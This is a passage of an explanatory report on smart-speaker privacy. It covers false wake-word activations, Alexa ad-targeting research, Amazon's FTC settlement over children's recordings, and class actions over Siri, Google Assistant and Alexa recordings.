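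"Computer" has eight sounds, and leaving out the p gives "commuter". The best weights the researchers found were 1.30 for a missing sound, 1.46 for a replaced sound and only 0.24 for an added one. L for "commuter" is therefore 1.30 / 8, or about 0.16. The low weight for added sounds means the detectors tolerated them fairly well, so a phrase could contain a good deal besides the wake word and still wake the speaker. The full formula also adjusts for particular sounds, since swapping one vowel for another is usually less noticeable than replacing a vowel with a consonant.

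This version worked fairly well for some wake words. Of the 100 words it ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker. The team also applied the method to transcripts of real dinner parties and found that "fresh parmesan" could be mistaken for "Amazon", "all acts of" for "Alexa" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri". But the researchers had fitted the formula to only 255 of the 826 cases, leaving out those that this kind of similarity could not explain.

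Other false wakes seemed mostly unrelated to the words. A car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa, although six hours of recorded noise without speech woke none of the speakers. Members of the Boston team read some of the subtitles aloud and could not wake the speakers, so the actor's voice, the background music or the room must also have mattered. *Narcos* caused the most false wakes per word, often during Spanish dialogue, and unclear or heavily accented speech caused others. People whose English the devices recognize poorly may therefore be recorded by accident more often, although neither team tested this in real households.

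The same clip did not always wake a speaker. In Boston, most false wakes occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. When a clip scores close to the detector's threshold, slight noise or starting the analysis a fraction of a second earlier can determine whether the speaker wakes. The German team found more repeatable false wakes. About three quarters of those on the Amazon and Google speakers happened at least four times in ten, but the team had already discarded the ones it could not confirm.

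The German researchers also gained full access to the software of an Echo bought in 2017 and found the threshold for waking it. The Echo scored each sound from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the wake word and woke if the score was above 0.57. While it was playing music or on a call, it woke above 0.43. The lower threshold presumably helped it detect its owner's voice over the music but also led to more mistakes. A score between 0.1 and the threshold counted as a near miss, and the Echo did not light up or send audio.

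The Echo sent one or two seconds of sound before Amazon's servers could reject a false wake. If the servers accepted it, the recording could run to ten seconds or more. The companies' servers generally accepted about half of the false wakes that reached them, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of 197, so Cortana rarely carried on recording, even though it woke more often than any other assistant in the test.

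The researchers recommended two-word wake phrases, such as "Hey Siri", because the extra word is easy to say and fewer ordinary phrases sound similar. They also warned against reusing a wake word in another language. In German, "am Sonntag" (on Sunday) sounds like "Amazon" and turns up regularly in weather forecasts. The Mandarin for "big brother" often activated a speaker set to "Echo".

### A month at home

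Laboratory speakers sat through television at close range for days on end. The March 2026 order in *Garner v. Amazon*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, has figures for how often an Alexa device in ordinary use decides whether to wake, and how often it is wrong:

2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes a month

That is one every 12 or 13 days.

Elsewhere in the order, the judge put false wakes at about 1% of recordings. If 2.4 false wakes a month are 1% of recordings, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day. The order does not give this total, and inferring it assumes that both rates describe the same devices over the same period and that each false wake leaves one recording. The total is at least plausible, since the median participant in the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues had accumulated about 130 recordings a month,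 and the plaintiffs' estimate of one to three false wakes a month would imply between 100 and 300 at the same 1% rate.

The same false wakes can be one in a million of a device's decisions and one in a hundred of its recordings. The first rate measures the detector's accuracy, but the second is more useful to an owner because decisions that don't wake the device leave no recording.

In a million homes with one device each, the same rate would produce 2.4 million false wakes a month, or about 80,000 a day. If each lasted four seconds, Amazon would receive about ten seconds of private sound a month from each household, or about 2,700 hours from all of them.

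The chance that a device gets through a month without a false wake is 0.999999 to the power of 2.4 million, or about 9%. About 91% of owners would therefore have at least one false wake in a month, and more than 99% would within two months. Real homes vary more than this calculation assumes, and a speaker in a spare bedroom may never wake by mistake, but most owners can expect a false wake eventually.

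According to the Washington court, Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to call them even "very rare" in public, because most people would eventually experience one. Both positions were reasonable, since a detector that makes one mistake in a million decisions is a good one, but a customer who hears "very rare" would expect to own an Echo for years without a mistake.

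The laboratory figures suggest more frequent errors than this. The Echo Dot in Germany woke to something other than "Alexa" about once every three hours, so seven or eight hours of television would cause as many false wakes as that estimate predicts for a month. But many speakers spend most of the day in a quiet room, and Amazon may have improved its detector since 2020. It is unclear from the order whether its figure includes false wakes that Amazon's servers caught. Owners in the 2019 survey judged more than 10% of their recordings unintentional, which makes the 1% figure less conclusive. A few false wakes a month is a fair estimate for an average device, but a home where the television is always on could have many more.

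### Advertisements based on requests

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) examined what else Amazon does with recordings that people make on purpose. The researchers could not look inside Amazon's servers, so they looked for effects on advertising.

The researchers created nine imaginary customers, each with one interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or religion. Each customer had its own Amazon account, Echo, internet address and browser. They installed 50 popular skills (apps for Alexa) for each interest, 450 in all, and had a synthetic voice say the sample requests that came with them. A tenth customer, the control, had an Echo but never installed or used a skill.

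The researchers then visited 200 websites as each customer, logged in to Amazon. When one of these pages loads, advertisers bid for its ad space, and the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where researchers can read them. Advertisers tend to pay more for a visitor they know something about. If the pet lover attracts higher bids than the control, and the two differ only in what they said to an Echo, someone has probably used those requests to target ads.

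Installing the skills made no clear difference to advertisers' bids. After a synthetic voice had used the skills, advertisers bid significantly more for six of the nine simulated customers than for the control. The median bid for the pet lover was about five times the control's.

News reports on the study often cited a larger figure, that bids rose "as much as 30×". This compares the highest bids for the health and fitness customer with the control's average bid. It summarizes the study poorly because the health and fitness customer was one of the three whose bids overall did not differ significantly from the control's.

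The most direct evidence came from Amazon's replies when the researchers requested the data it held on each customer. For three of the nine customers, the reply included a list of advertising interests. Amazon listed fashion and beauty products for the fashion customer, and home and kitchen goods for the smart-home customer. A later list for the smart-home customer also included pet supplies, so Amazon's guesses were not always accurate.

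The researchers examined 255 advertisements from Amazon and found only a few that matched a customer's interest. Only the health customer, who had an air-quality skill, saw an advertisement for a dehumidifier, which appeared seven times.

The experiment used only one account for each interest, so a quirk of one account could be mistaken for an effect of the interest, and its significance tests do not rule this out. The researchers visited the sites 25 times after using the skills, which evens out day-to-day changes but not differences between accounts. A repeat with several accounts for each interest would be more convincing. Still, Amazon's own lists of interests make it hard to doubt the main conclusion that Amazon used requests to Alexa for advertising.

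The researchers learned less about who else saw the data. Forty-one companies sent browser identifiers to Amazon, and advertisers that did so generally bid more than those that did not. But Amazon sent none back in the traffic the researchers could see, and they found no clear sign that the skills' makers were behind the targeting.

Amazon did not deny the main finding. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*, the company said that if a customer asked Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song could inform ads on Amazon and on other sites where it places them. It also said it did not sell data or share Alexa requests with advertising networks. After an early version of the paper appeared in April 2022, Amazon changed its Alexa privacy pages to mention advertising. Iqbal and colleagues had searched those pages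 for such a statement and found none.

Much of the argument that followed was about the phrase "voice data". The early version of the paper concluded that Amazon "processes voice data to infer user interests", and Tom's Guide repeated the phrase in its headline, *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. The published version uses "smart speaker interaction data", which is more accurate because the experiment cannot show whether Amazon used the sound of a request, its transcript, or just the fact that a customer had opened a skill about dogs.

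Amazon relied on the same distinction. In court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Alexa Users Seek To Revive Privacy Claims Over Ad Targeting*, it argued that the record of a dog-toy purchase is the same whether the customer typed or spoke the order, and that this record differs from a recording or transcript. The argument is fair but incomplete, because someone who asks Alexa for a song has said the same thing whichever file Amazon consults. The owners surveyed in 2019 also objected to ads based on transcripts about as often as to ads based on audio.

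### Gray v. Amazon

Two Echo owners, James Gray of Ohio and Scott Horton of Massachusetts, sued Amazon in June 2022, soon after the early version of the paper appeared. They cited three statements Amazon spokespeople made to the press between 2017 and 2019. The spokespeople had said that Amazon did "not use customers' voice recordings for targeted advertising", according to Law Street Media's *Amazon Wins Dismissal of Alexa’s Voice Data Collection Suit*.

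Judge Barbara Rothstein dismissed the case in early 2023. On 29 March, according to FBT Gibbons' *I'm Sorry, Motion Denied*, she refused to let the plaintiffs file a revised complaint because it contained no important new facts. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld both decisions in *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024). Customers had accepted Alexa's terms of use, which incorporated Amazon's general privacy notice, and the panel held that the notice disclosed clearly enough that Amazon would use voice data for targeted advertising.

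The press statements did not help the plaintiffs because they had not claimed to have seen or heard the statements before buying their devices. The Ninth Circuit also rejected a claim that Amazon had exploited their voices commercially, because the relevant law covers using someone's voice in an advertisement. The court denied their request for a new hearing (MediaPost, *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*).

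Amazon won at a stage where judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so no court decided what Amazon had done with the recordings. The ruling neither confirms that Amazon used recordings for advertising nor clears it of having misled the press. It does show how little a company has to tell customers, since ten researchers had looked for a disclosure in Amazon's privacy policy and Alexa pages and found none they considered clear.

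### The belief that speakers eavesdrop for advertising

Many people also suspect that smart speakers listen to ordinary conversation and use it to choose advertisements. This suspicion is as old as the Echo and appears in the 2014 Robohub commentary about peanut butter and jelly.

The advertising study tested only requests that began with the wake word, so it does not show whether Echos use overheard conversation to target ads, although it is sometimes taken as proof that they do. The same method would be well suited to testing this. Researchers could set up two Echos with new accounts, talk about dogs beside one of them for a week without saying "Alexa", and compare how much dog-food companies bid to advertise to each account.

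Without such a test, the best evidence is the data the speakers send. The Boston and London experiments found short, irregular false wakes and no constant stream of audio. In Germany, Schönherr and colleagues decrypted the traffic from one old Echo and confirmed that it sent sound from the microphone only while its light was on. Their less detailed analysis of traffic from other brands suggested the same, except that a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word without turning on its light, apparently so that the servers could override the device's decision.

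False wakes give a company some overheard conversation, roughly ten seconds a month, but a household's searches and orders are a much better guide to what it wants to buy. They probably explain most of the coincidences people notice between their conversations and the ads they see, since someone who talks about a holiday has often looked one up too, or lives with someone who has.

Amazon did patent a way to choose advertisements from the sound of a customer's voice, such as cough drops for someone with a cold, which gives suspicious owners some support. Iqbal and colleagues mentioned the patent in the early version of their paper, but they accepted that Amazon was not using recordings directly for advertising. Companies patent many things they never build.

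The German team also found that each Echo kept a list of about 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of commercials then on the air, and ignored the wake word when it recognised one of them. The list was meant to stop Amazon's own commercials from waking every Echo in the country. The Echo also reported its matches to Amazon. The researchers warned that Amazon could use these reports to work out what a household watched, though they had no evidence that it did.

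### Apps that keep listening

Third-party apps were a more realistic way to eavesdrop through a smart speaker. Once a customer opens an app, it can ask questions and wait for answers, so a malicious app could appear to have finished and keep listening. Security researchers demonstrated this in 2019 with apps for both Alexa and Google's assistant. Amazon and Google removed the apps and said they were tightening their checks.

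Other researchers showed that an attacker could give an app a name that sounds like a popular one, so that a misheard request would open the attacker's app. In either case, the attacker would normally receive only words from the transcript, but that would be enough to collect a password from someone who thought Alexa was asking for it.

Amazon reviews Alexa skills before it publishes them. It bans them from collecting details such as bank account numbers and requires them to get the customer's permission to see an email address or location. But Iqbal and colleagues cited earlier studies in which rule-breaking skills passed the review and thousands of skills already in the store broke the rules. Of the 450 popular skills in their own experiment, only 188 had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies did not mention Alexa or Amazon.

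## The US government's case over children's recordings, 2023

On 31 May 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over Alexa in federal court in Washington State. The government accused Amazon of failing some of the customers who had deleted recordings, which few of the speaker owners surveyed in 2019 had ever done. Amazon had signed a settlement a week before the suit, so the two sides never argued the case before a judge.

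### What the law on children's data requires

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. It covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child that young. The FTC's rule under the Act gives these companies four main duties:

- They must tell parents what they collect from children and how they use it.
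- They must get consent before collecting it, using a method that makes it likely the person agreeing really is the parent.
- They must let parents review the data, delete it and refuse further collection.
- They must keep the data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for.

A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, whatever the child says in it. Even if a parent consents to the collection, the company can keep the recording only for a limited time.

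COPPA applies more clearly to a speaker made for children than to a family Echo that a child happens to use. Amazon launched the Echo Dot Kids Edition in May 2018 for about $70. Parents created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, and Amazon linked the child's recordings and transcripts to it. More than 800,000 children had profiles by the time of the lawsuit.

A year after the launch, two advocacy groups complained to the FTC about Amazon's handling of children's voices, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Amazon $25M Over Children's Voice Recordings*. One was Fairplay, formerly the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, which had campaigned against Hello Barbie under that earlier name. The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information that July.

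### What the government alleged

The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon, by default, kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, even for thousands of children who had stopped using their profiles. Automatic deletion became available in September 2019, but parents had to turn it on.

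Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer children's requests, let parents review them, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that parents do not need recordings kept forever to supervise a child.

The government simply asserted that Amazon did not need to keep the recordings indefinitely to improve speech recognition. This was the least developed part of its argument. Amazon had a real interest in training on children's recordings, since children's speech differs from adults' and a system trained mostly on adults will understand children less well. But old recordings could be useful without being necessary, because hundreds of thousands of children were talking to Alexa and giving Amazon a steady supply of new examples.

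Amazon told customers that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. The government also alleged that, until mid-2019, when a customer did so, Amazon erased the audio but kept the written transcript in some of its storage systems, where it remained available for improving Alexa. The play button and the text both disappeared from the customer's screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted both the audio and the transcript.

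Location data had a similar problem, which affected users of the Alexa phone app in general. The app asked for the phone's location so that Alexa could answer questions about things like nearby restaurants. When users deleted this information, copies remained in secondary storage, and Amazon employees regularly used data from that storage to improve Alexa.

According to the Justice Department, Amazon discovered the fault in February 2018 and wrongly marked it as corrected that October. In April 2019 it found the fault was still there, and in September it acted to correct it. It then found further deletion errors five times, the last in early 2022. When the lawsuit was filed, Amazon had never told users that it had kept location data they tried to delete.

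The government also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it. Many did not work on Alexa products. This figure counts everyone who could have opened recordings, whether or not they did, whereas the thousands of people Bloomberg described in 2019 were reviewers.

No court tested these allegations, but some have support from Amazon. In its 2019 letter to Senator Coons, the company acknowledged that it was still working to clear deleted transcripts from some systems. The government also said the findings about location data came from Amazon's own checks. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether these practices broke the law.

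### What Amazon had to do

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. That is about $31 for each child with a profile, less than half the price of an Echo Dot Kids Edition. Amazon's annual revenue was above $380 billion, so it took in $25 million roughly every 35 minutes. In 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it illegally collected children's data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

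The settlement also included a permanent injunction, as the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* announced. The Justice Department's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out what Amazon must do:

- It must identify children's Alexa profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.
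- When customers ask it to delete voice recordings or location data, it must delete them, including full transcripts. When a parent asks, it must delete all the personal information Alexa has collected from the child.
- It must not mislead customers about what it keeps, who can see it or how they can delete it.
- It must explain its practices publicly and tell customers about the case.
- It must run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years. The order requires no such programme for voice recordings.

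Once Amazon has processed a deletion, the order also bars it from using the deleted data to create or improve a "data product", a term that covers models and anything else Amazon develops from the data. Amazon can keep using products it made before then. If it trains a speech model on a child's recordings in May and the parent deletes them in June, Amazon can keep the model but can't use those recordings to train another one in July.

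The FTC announced that the order would prohibit Amazon from using "such data to train its algorithms". This is accurate for data that Amazon had to delete, but a parent could easily conclude, wrongly, that Amazon had to stop training Alexa on children's voices. The order also sets no time limit for keeping the recordings of a child who still uses Alexa. COPPA's general limit still applies to those recordings, but the order's specific remedy covers only abandoned profiles and deletion requests.

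The same day, the FTC announced a separate settlement with Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. It accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, and of having security so poor that hackers took over cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and, unlike Amazon in the Alexa case, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully viewed.

The Alexa order also applies to any comparable service that replaces Alexa, so Amazon can't avoid it by renaming the assistant. An Amazon vice president must certify compliance to the FTC every year for ten years. The FTC lists the case as pending on its website. The order does not require anyone to publish the certificates, so parents still have no simple way to check that Amazon has deleted what they asked it to.

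### Amazon's defence

Amazon denied breaking the law, but in the order itself it neither admitted nor denied the specific allegations. It said it had designed its children's service to comply with COPPA and had discussed its approach with the FTC before adding Alexa to the service. According to Amazon, it obtained parents' consent, explained its practices to them and let them delete recordings or choose not to save any. It also said it did not show children advertisements based on their interests and never sold customers' data.

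Much of Amazon's defence addressed accusations the government had not made. The complaint did not allege that Amazon collected children's voices without consent or used them for advertising. Amazon's statement described the deletion controls available in 2023 but did not explain why transcripts had survived earlier deletions.

Amazon defended keeping recordings until parents deleted them, saying this showed parents how their children used Alexa and helped it improve its services. Some parents do value the recordings, like the owner in the Michigan study who replayed their children's old requests. But Amazon could have let such parents choose to keep recordings and deleted everyone else's after a set period. It took much the same approach to inactive profiles, which it said it would remove unless parents wanted to keep them.

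### Why the case mattered beyond children

Only one of the government's four charges relied on COPPA. The others relied on the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which protects customers of any age.

Two of these charges alleged that Amazon had deceived customers by keeping some of their recordings and location data after telling them they could delete this data. The government did not have to show that anyone at Amazon meant to mislead customers or that an outsider had obtained the data.

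The charge over transcripts depended on whether "voice recordings" included them. Amazon could have argued that a transcript is not a recording, and companies often treat the two differently. The government argued that the promise implicitly covered both. There is good evidence for this reading, because customers who saw the text disappear from the screen had no reason to think that Amazon still had it.

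The remaining charge was unfairness. To prove it, the government would have had to show that Amazon's practices caused or were likely to cause substantial harm, that customers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that other benefits did not outweigh it. The government's case was strongest on the second point, since customers cannot inspect Amazon's servers and Amazon had not told them when deletion failed. The harm was harder to show. The government pointed to unauthorised use of private information and unnecessary access by employees, but did not identify anyone whose recording an employee had misused.

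Private plaintiffs have also accused Amazon of failing to delete recordings. The government's case showed that a regulator could treat failed deletion as an offence even without a leak. This matters because smart-speaker makers often answer privacy concerns by pointing to the controls they offer. Customers who delete recordings have usually thought about privacy more than most, and they rely on the company to carry out a deletion they cannot see.

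The FTC also used the case to warn companies collecting data to train artificial intelligence. Samuel Levine, who directed its consumer protection bureau, said COPPA did not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". In a blog post for businesses, the FTC quoted its commissioners' view that "machine learning is not a license to break the law". It also told companies that rely on human review to first set strict limits on employees' access.

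The case changed less for adults than these statements suggest. The government noted that Amazon also kept adults' recordings indefinitely, but it listed only the indefinite storage of children's recordings as unlawful and sought a financial penalty only for the COPPA violations. Adults gained a stronger claim to have Amazon honour their deletion requests, but Amazon could still keep their recordings until they asked. The EDPB's objection to indefinite storage, by contrast, covered users of any age.

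### New rules on children's voices

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most changes. The old rule set no specific time limits on keeping data, and some commenters feared that companies would take this as permission to keep it for ever. The new rule explicitly bans indefinite storage and requires companies to publish a policy stating why they collect children's data, why they need to keep it and when they will delete it.

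Several companies and trade groups asked for exceptions, for example to preserve a child's scores in an online game. Others asked the FTC to confirm that a company could keep data at a parent's request. The FTC added no exception for either. A parent's request may still justify keeping data longer, but apparently not permanently.

The new rule still lets companies keep children's data to improve their products, provided they disclose that purpose and set a time for deletion. The FTC clarified this after an advertising trade group asked whether product improvement would count as a forbidden "secondary purpose", and it removed that confusing phrase from the rule. Improving Alexa can therefore justify keeping a child's recording for a limited time. The rule sets no maximum number of months, so how long is reasonable remains open to dispute.

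A company must now get separate consent from parents before giving children's data to another company to train artificial intelligence, because the FTC does not consider such training integral to the service. The requirement would not apply if Amazon trained its own models on recordings that parents had already agreed to let it collect and use.

Voiceprints, which are stored numerical profiles that software can use to recognise a speaker, now explicitly count as personal information. The FTC had proposed including any "data derived from voice data", but companies objected that much of that data could not identify anyone. The final wording covers a profile that can recognise a child, even if the company has not used it for that purpose.

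The rule also makes an exception for simple voice requests, which the FTC had allowed as a matter of policy since 2017. A company does not need a parent's consent to collect a recording of a child's voice if all of these conditions hold:

1. It collects no other personal information with the recording.
2. It uses the recording only to answer the child's request.
3. It does not disclose the recording to anyone.
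4. It deletes the recording immediately after answering.

The company must still describe the practice in its online privacy notice. As the government described it, Amazon's children's service would not have qualified for the exception, because Amazon linked recordings to a named child and kept them to improve Alexa. The exception gives companies a reason to build a simpler speaker that does not keep requests, because it can answer a child without the company first getting the parents' permission.

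Retailers can also set stricter conditions than the law does. In late November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's toys with AI chatbots. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon then removed a number of them. Amazon said that brands selling such toys needed its approval and had to meet additional privacy and safety requirements. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that some toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which ones to approve.

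## Lawsuits over consent to recording, 2019–2026

Within weeks of the 2019 reports that people were listening to recordings, owners of Apple and Google devices sued in California over conversations the devices had recorded by accident. Apple settled for $95 million and Google for $68 million. Amazon fought similar claims in Washington State and Illinois, and judges in those cases had to say more about what counts as consent.

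### What Apple and Google paid

Fumiko Lopez and others sued Apple in August 2019, alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations when nobody had said "Hey Siri" and that Apple had shared the recordings with contractors. According to Levine's *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement*, two plaintiffs reported seeing advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them near their devices. The two sides settled before a jury considered that claim.

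Apple had damaged its own defence by letting its automatic deletion of Siri data continue during the lawsuit. In June 2024 Judge Jeffrey White penalised the company for this and decided that a jury could hold the missing data against it. Prompt deletion is usually good for privacy, but a company has to keep possible evidence once someone has sued it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apple acknowledged no wrongdoing in the settlement. The deal covered people in the United States who had owned a Siri device, such as an iPhone or HomePod, between September 2014 and the end of 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that claimants had to confirm under oath that Siri had activated by accident during a conversation they meant to keep private. They could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices.

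About 2.19 million of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people filed claims, and in January 2026 they received about $8 per device. They got that much only because so few applied. The lawyers had asked for $28.5 million, or 30% of the fund, which the judge called "legally appropriate" in August 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal*). If the lawyers received all of it, the remaining $66.5 million would have come to 78 cents for each eligible person.

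Fewer than 3% of eligible people filed claims, but this doesn't show that the rest were unconcerned. Many people ignore emails about settlements, and those who had never noticed their device activating by mistake could not honestly swear that it had.

Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings collected before October 2019 and to explain on a web page how customers could opt in to sharing audio, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Sources disagree about when the judge gave final approval. Mealey's' *$95 Million Settlement Of Siri Eavesdropping Class Action Gets Final Approval* (2025) reported it on 16 September 2025, while *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, from Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives the date as 16 October.

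The Google case, Kumandan v. Google, began in July 2019 and took a year longer to finish. The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant recorded people who had neither said "Hey Google" nor pressed a button. They said sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could also set off a recording, and that Google sent recordings to contractors without permission. Google denied wrongdoing but settled after the judge set a trial for September 2025.

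Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). About 1.49 million people had filed claims. People who bought Google's devices should receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations Assistant recorded by mistake should receive about $2 to $10. The lawyers get about $22.7 million, a third of the fund, plus $1 million in costs. The four people who led the case get $5,000 each, half what they had asked for. No payments could go out until the court entered its final judgment.

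### Why Google's buyers had the stronger case

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. A judge must certify the class first. When the class wants money, the judge usually has to find that the questions its members share matter more than those that differ from person to person.

In July 2022 the plaintiffs suing Google asked Judge Freeman to certify three classes: people who had bought a Google device, users whose devices had recorded them after activating by mistake, and users whose recordings had gone to a human reviewer. She certified only the class of buyers, who could sue for breach of contract and unfair competition.

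The most likely explanation is that the buyers' claims were more alike. Each had bought a device and could point to the same promises from Google about when it would record. A claim over a recorded conversation depends on facts that differ from person to person, such as whether the conversation was private and whether that person had agreed to be recorded. The judge in the Amazon case in Washington refused to certify a class of bystanders for a similar reason.

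The settlement could still pay people outside the buyers' class, because nobody would have to prove those points at trial. People who were recorded but didn't buy the speaker can expect less money than buyers, probably because their legal position is weaker.

### How Alexa customers lost in Garner v. Amazon

Echo households sued Amazon in Seattle in June 2021, accusing it of secretly recording their conversations and using the recordings for its own purposes. The plaintiffs included registered users and bystanders. In September 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik ordered Amazon to hand back business documents that it had "improperly" tried to withhold as confidential legal communications, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

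In July 2025 the judge certified a nationwide class of registrants but refused to certify a class of bystanders. Washington law applied to all the registrants, wherever they lived, under the terms they had accepted. Because the bystanders had not agreed to any terms, their claims fell under the wiretap laws of several states and depended heavily on what each of them knew.

Those terms also hurt the registrants, whose wiretap claims the judge had dismissed early in the case because they had agreed to the terms when they set up their devices. He dismissed the class's remaining claim, under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, on 31 March 2026.

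To win under the Act, a customer must show that a company did something unfair or deceptive in the course of business, that this affected the public interest, and that it caused the customer to lose money or property. Conduct is deceptive if the overall impression it gives could mislead a substantial part of the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

The plaintiffs said that Amazon had hidden several practices. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington considered each in turn:

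| Practice | Could it have deceived customers? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| False wakes, and how often they happen | No | Amazon disclosed them during registration and gave no misleading figure for their frequency |
| Sending sound from just before the wake word | No | Amazon's published answers to customers had mentioned it since 2014 |
| Keeping recordings indefinitely and using them to improve other Amazon services | No | Amazon had disclosed this repeatedly |
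| Giving hundreds of employees access | No | The plaintiffs identified no misleading statement about it |
| Keeping, reviewing and using recordings from false wakes | Assumed so, for part of the period | Amazon had clearly disclosed this since at least 2019 |
| Failing to delete recordings or transcripts on request | Assumed so | Amazon had promised deletion |

Amazon had asked the judge to end the claim without a trial, so he made the two assumptions in the plaintiffs' favour. He still dismissed the claim, because none of the plaintiffs could link a loss to either practice.

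None of the plaintiffs said they had ever tried to delete a recording, and Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the recordings of false wakes from their accounts. Amazon's deletion and human review practices therefore could not have harmed the plaintiffs, even if they harmed others.

The plaintiffs also argued that before 2019 Amazon had taken valuable voice data from false wakes without paying for it. The judge assumed that this was a real loss, but the plaintiffs had to show that it would not have happened without Amazon's deception. They offered no evidence that they had seen or read the documents they called misleading, so they could not show that those documents had persuaded them to buy or use an Echo. The judge cited Gray v. Amazon, the failed lawsuit over advertising, for the same rule.

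### If almost nobody reads the terms

If hardly anyone reads such documents, the rule on causation seems to protect a company from claims by nearly every customer it might mislead. This objection is serious, but the rule has a sound reason behind it. A buyer who never read a false sentence on a help page would have acted the same way if it had been corrected, so the sentence caused that buyer no loss to compensate.

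The objection is stronger when applied to the whole ruling, because Amazon benefited twice from unread documents. In deciding whether Amazon had deceived the public, the judge counted its published answers in its favour, even though customers did not have to open them. He found them easy to reach and clearly written, and said plaintiffs could not ignore parts of what Amazon had disclosed. The plaintiffs then lost on causation because they could not show that they had read the disclosures.

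The two steps are consistent because one concerns what the public could have found out and the other concerns what caused a particular person's loss. Together, though, they mean that an accurate disclosure protects the company even if nobody reads it, and that in a case like this the company isn't liable for a misleading disclosure unless a customer can prove they read it.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure did not reach many customers. Fewer than half of the speaker owners whom Malkin and colleagues surveyed in 2019 knew that companies kept recordings indefinitely, a practice that Judge Lasnik said Amazon had disclosed "clearly and repeatedly". Customers can be unaware of a practice without having been deceived about it, but given the survey results, publishing a practice is weak evidence that customers understood it. In the Illinois case over Alexa voiceprints, a plaintiff, Jason Stebbins,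 said he had not known that the blue words "conditions of use" on his screen were a link.

Amazon has contrary evidence from an expert it hired for the Illinois case, who surveyed people about the screens customers see when they teach Alexa to recognise their voices. About 87% took these disclosures to mean that Amazon collected a biometric voiceprint. This suggests people can understand such disclosures when asked about them, but it is much weaker evidence of how many customers read them while setting up a new speaker.

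The causation rule also doesn't account for people who learn about a disclosure from the news without reading it, as happened with Samsung's television policy in 2015. If Amazon had clearly stated in 2017 that it kept accidental recordings and that people might listen to them, reporters would probably have noticed, and some customers might have decided against an Echo because of the coverage. But any one customer would struggle to prove this, and the judge found no evidence that what Amazon wrote had influenced these plaintiffs.

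A customer who had read and relied on Amazon's promise to delete recordings, then tried to have theirs deleted, would have a better case but would still have to show a loss of money or property. The government did not need to find such a customer before accusing Amazon in 2023 of deception over deletion. Regulators seem better placed than customers to bring cases over practices like this, which are hidden and cause each customer little loss.

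In April 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lasnik to restore their consumer claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May. That was still the latest development Law360 listed in mid-June, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

This request is difficult for the plaintiffs because, even if they persuaded the judge that Amazon had disclosed false wakes poorly, they would still need evidence that the poor disclosure caused their loss.

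### Why some bystanders could still sue

Wiretap laws forbid intercepting or recording certain conversations without consent. Bystanders suing under them need not prove that they bought anything or relied on a company's statement. Amazon therefore tried to show that the bystanders had consented, or that somebody had consented for them.

Its simplest argument was that one member of a couple could register a device on behalf of both. This argument succeeded against Michael McNealy. He had bought the first device with his wife, let her use his name for anything to do with electronics, and asked for features that she set up for him. The judge held that she had acted as his agent and that her acceptance of the terms bound him.

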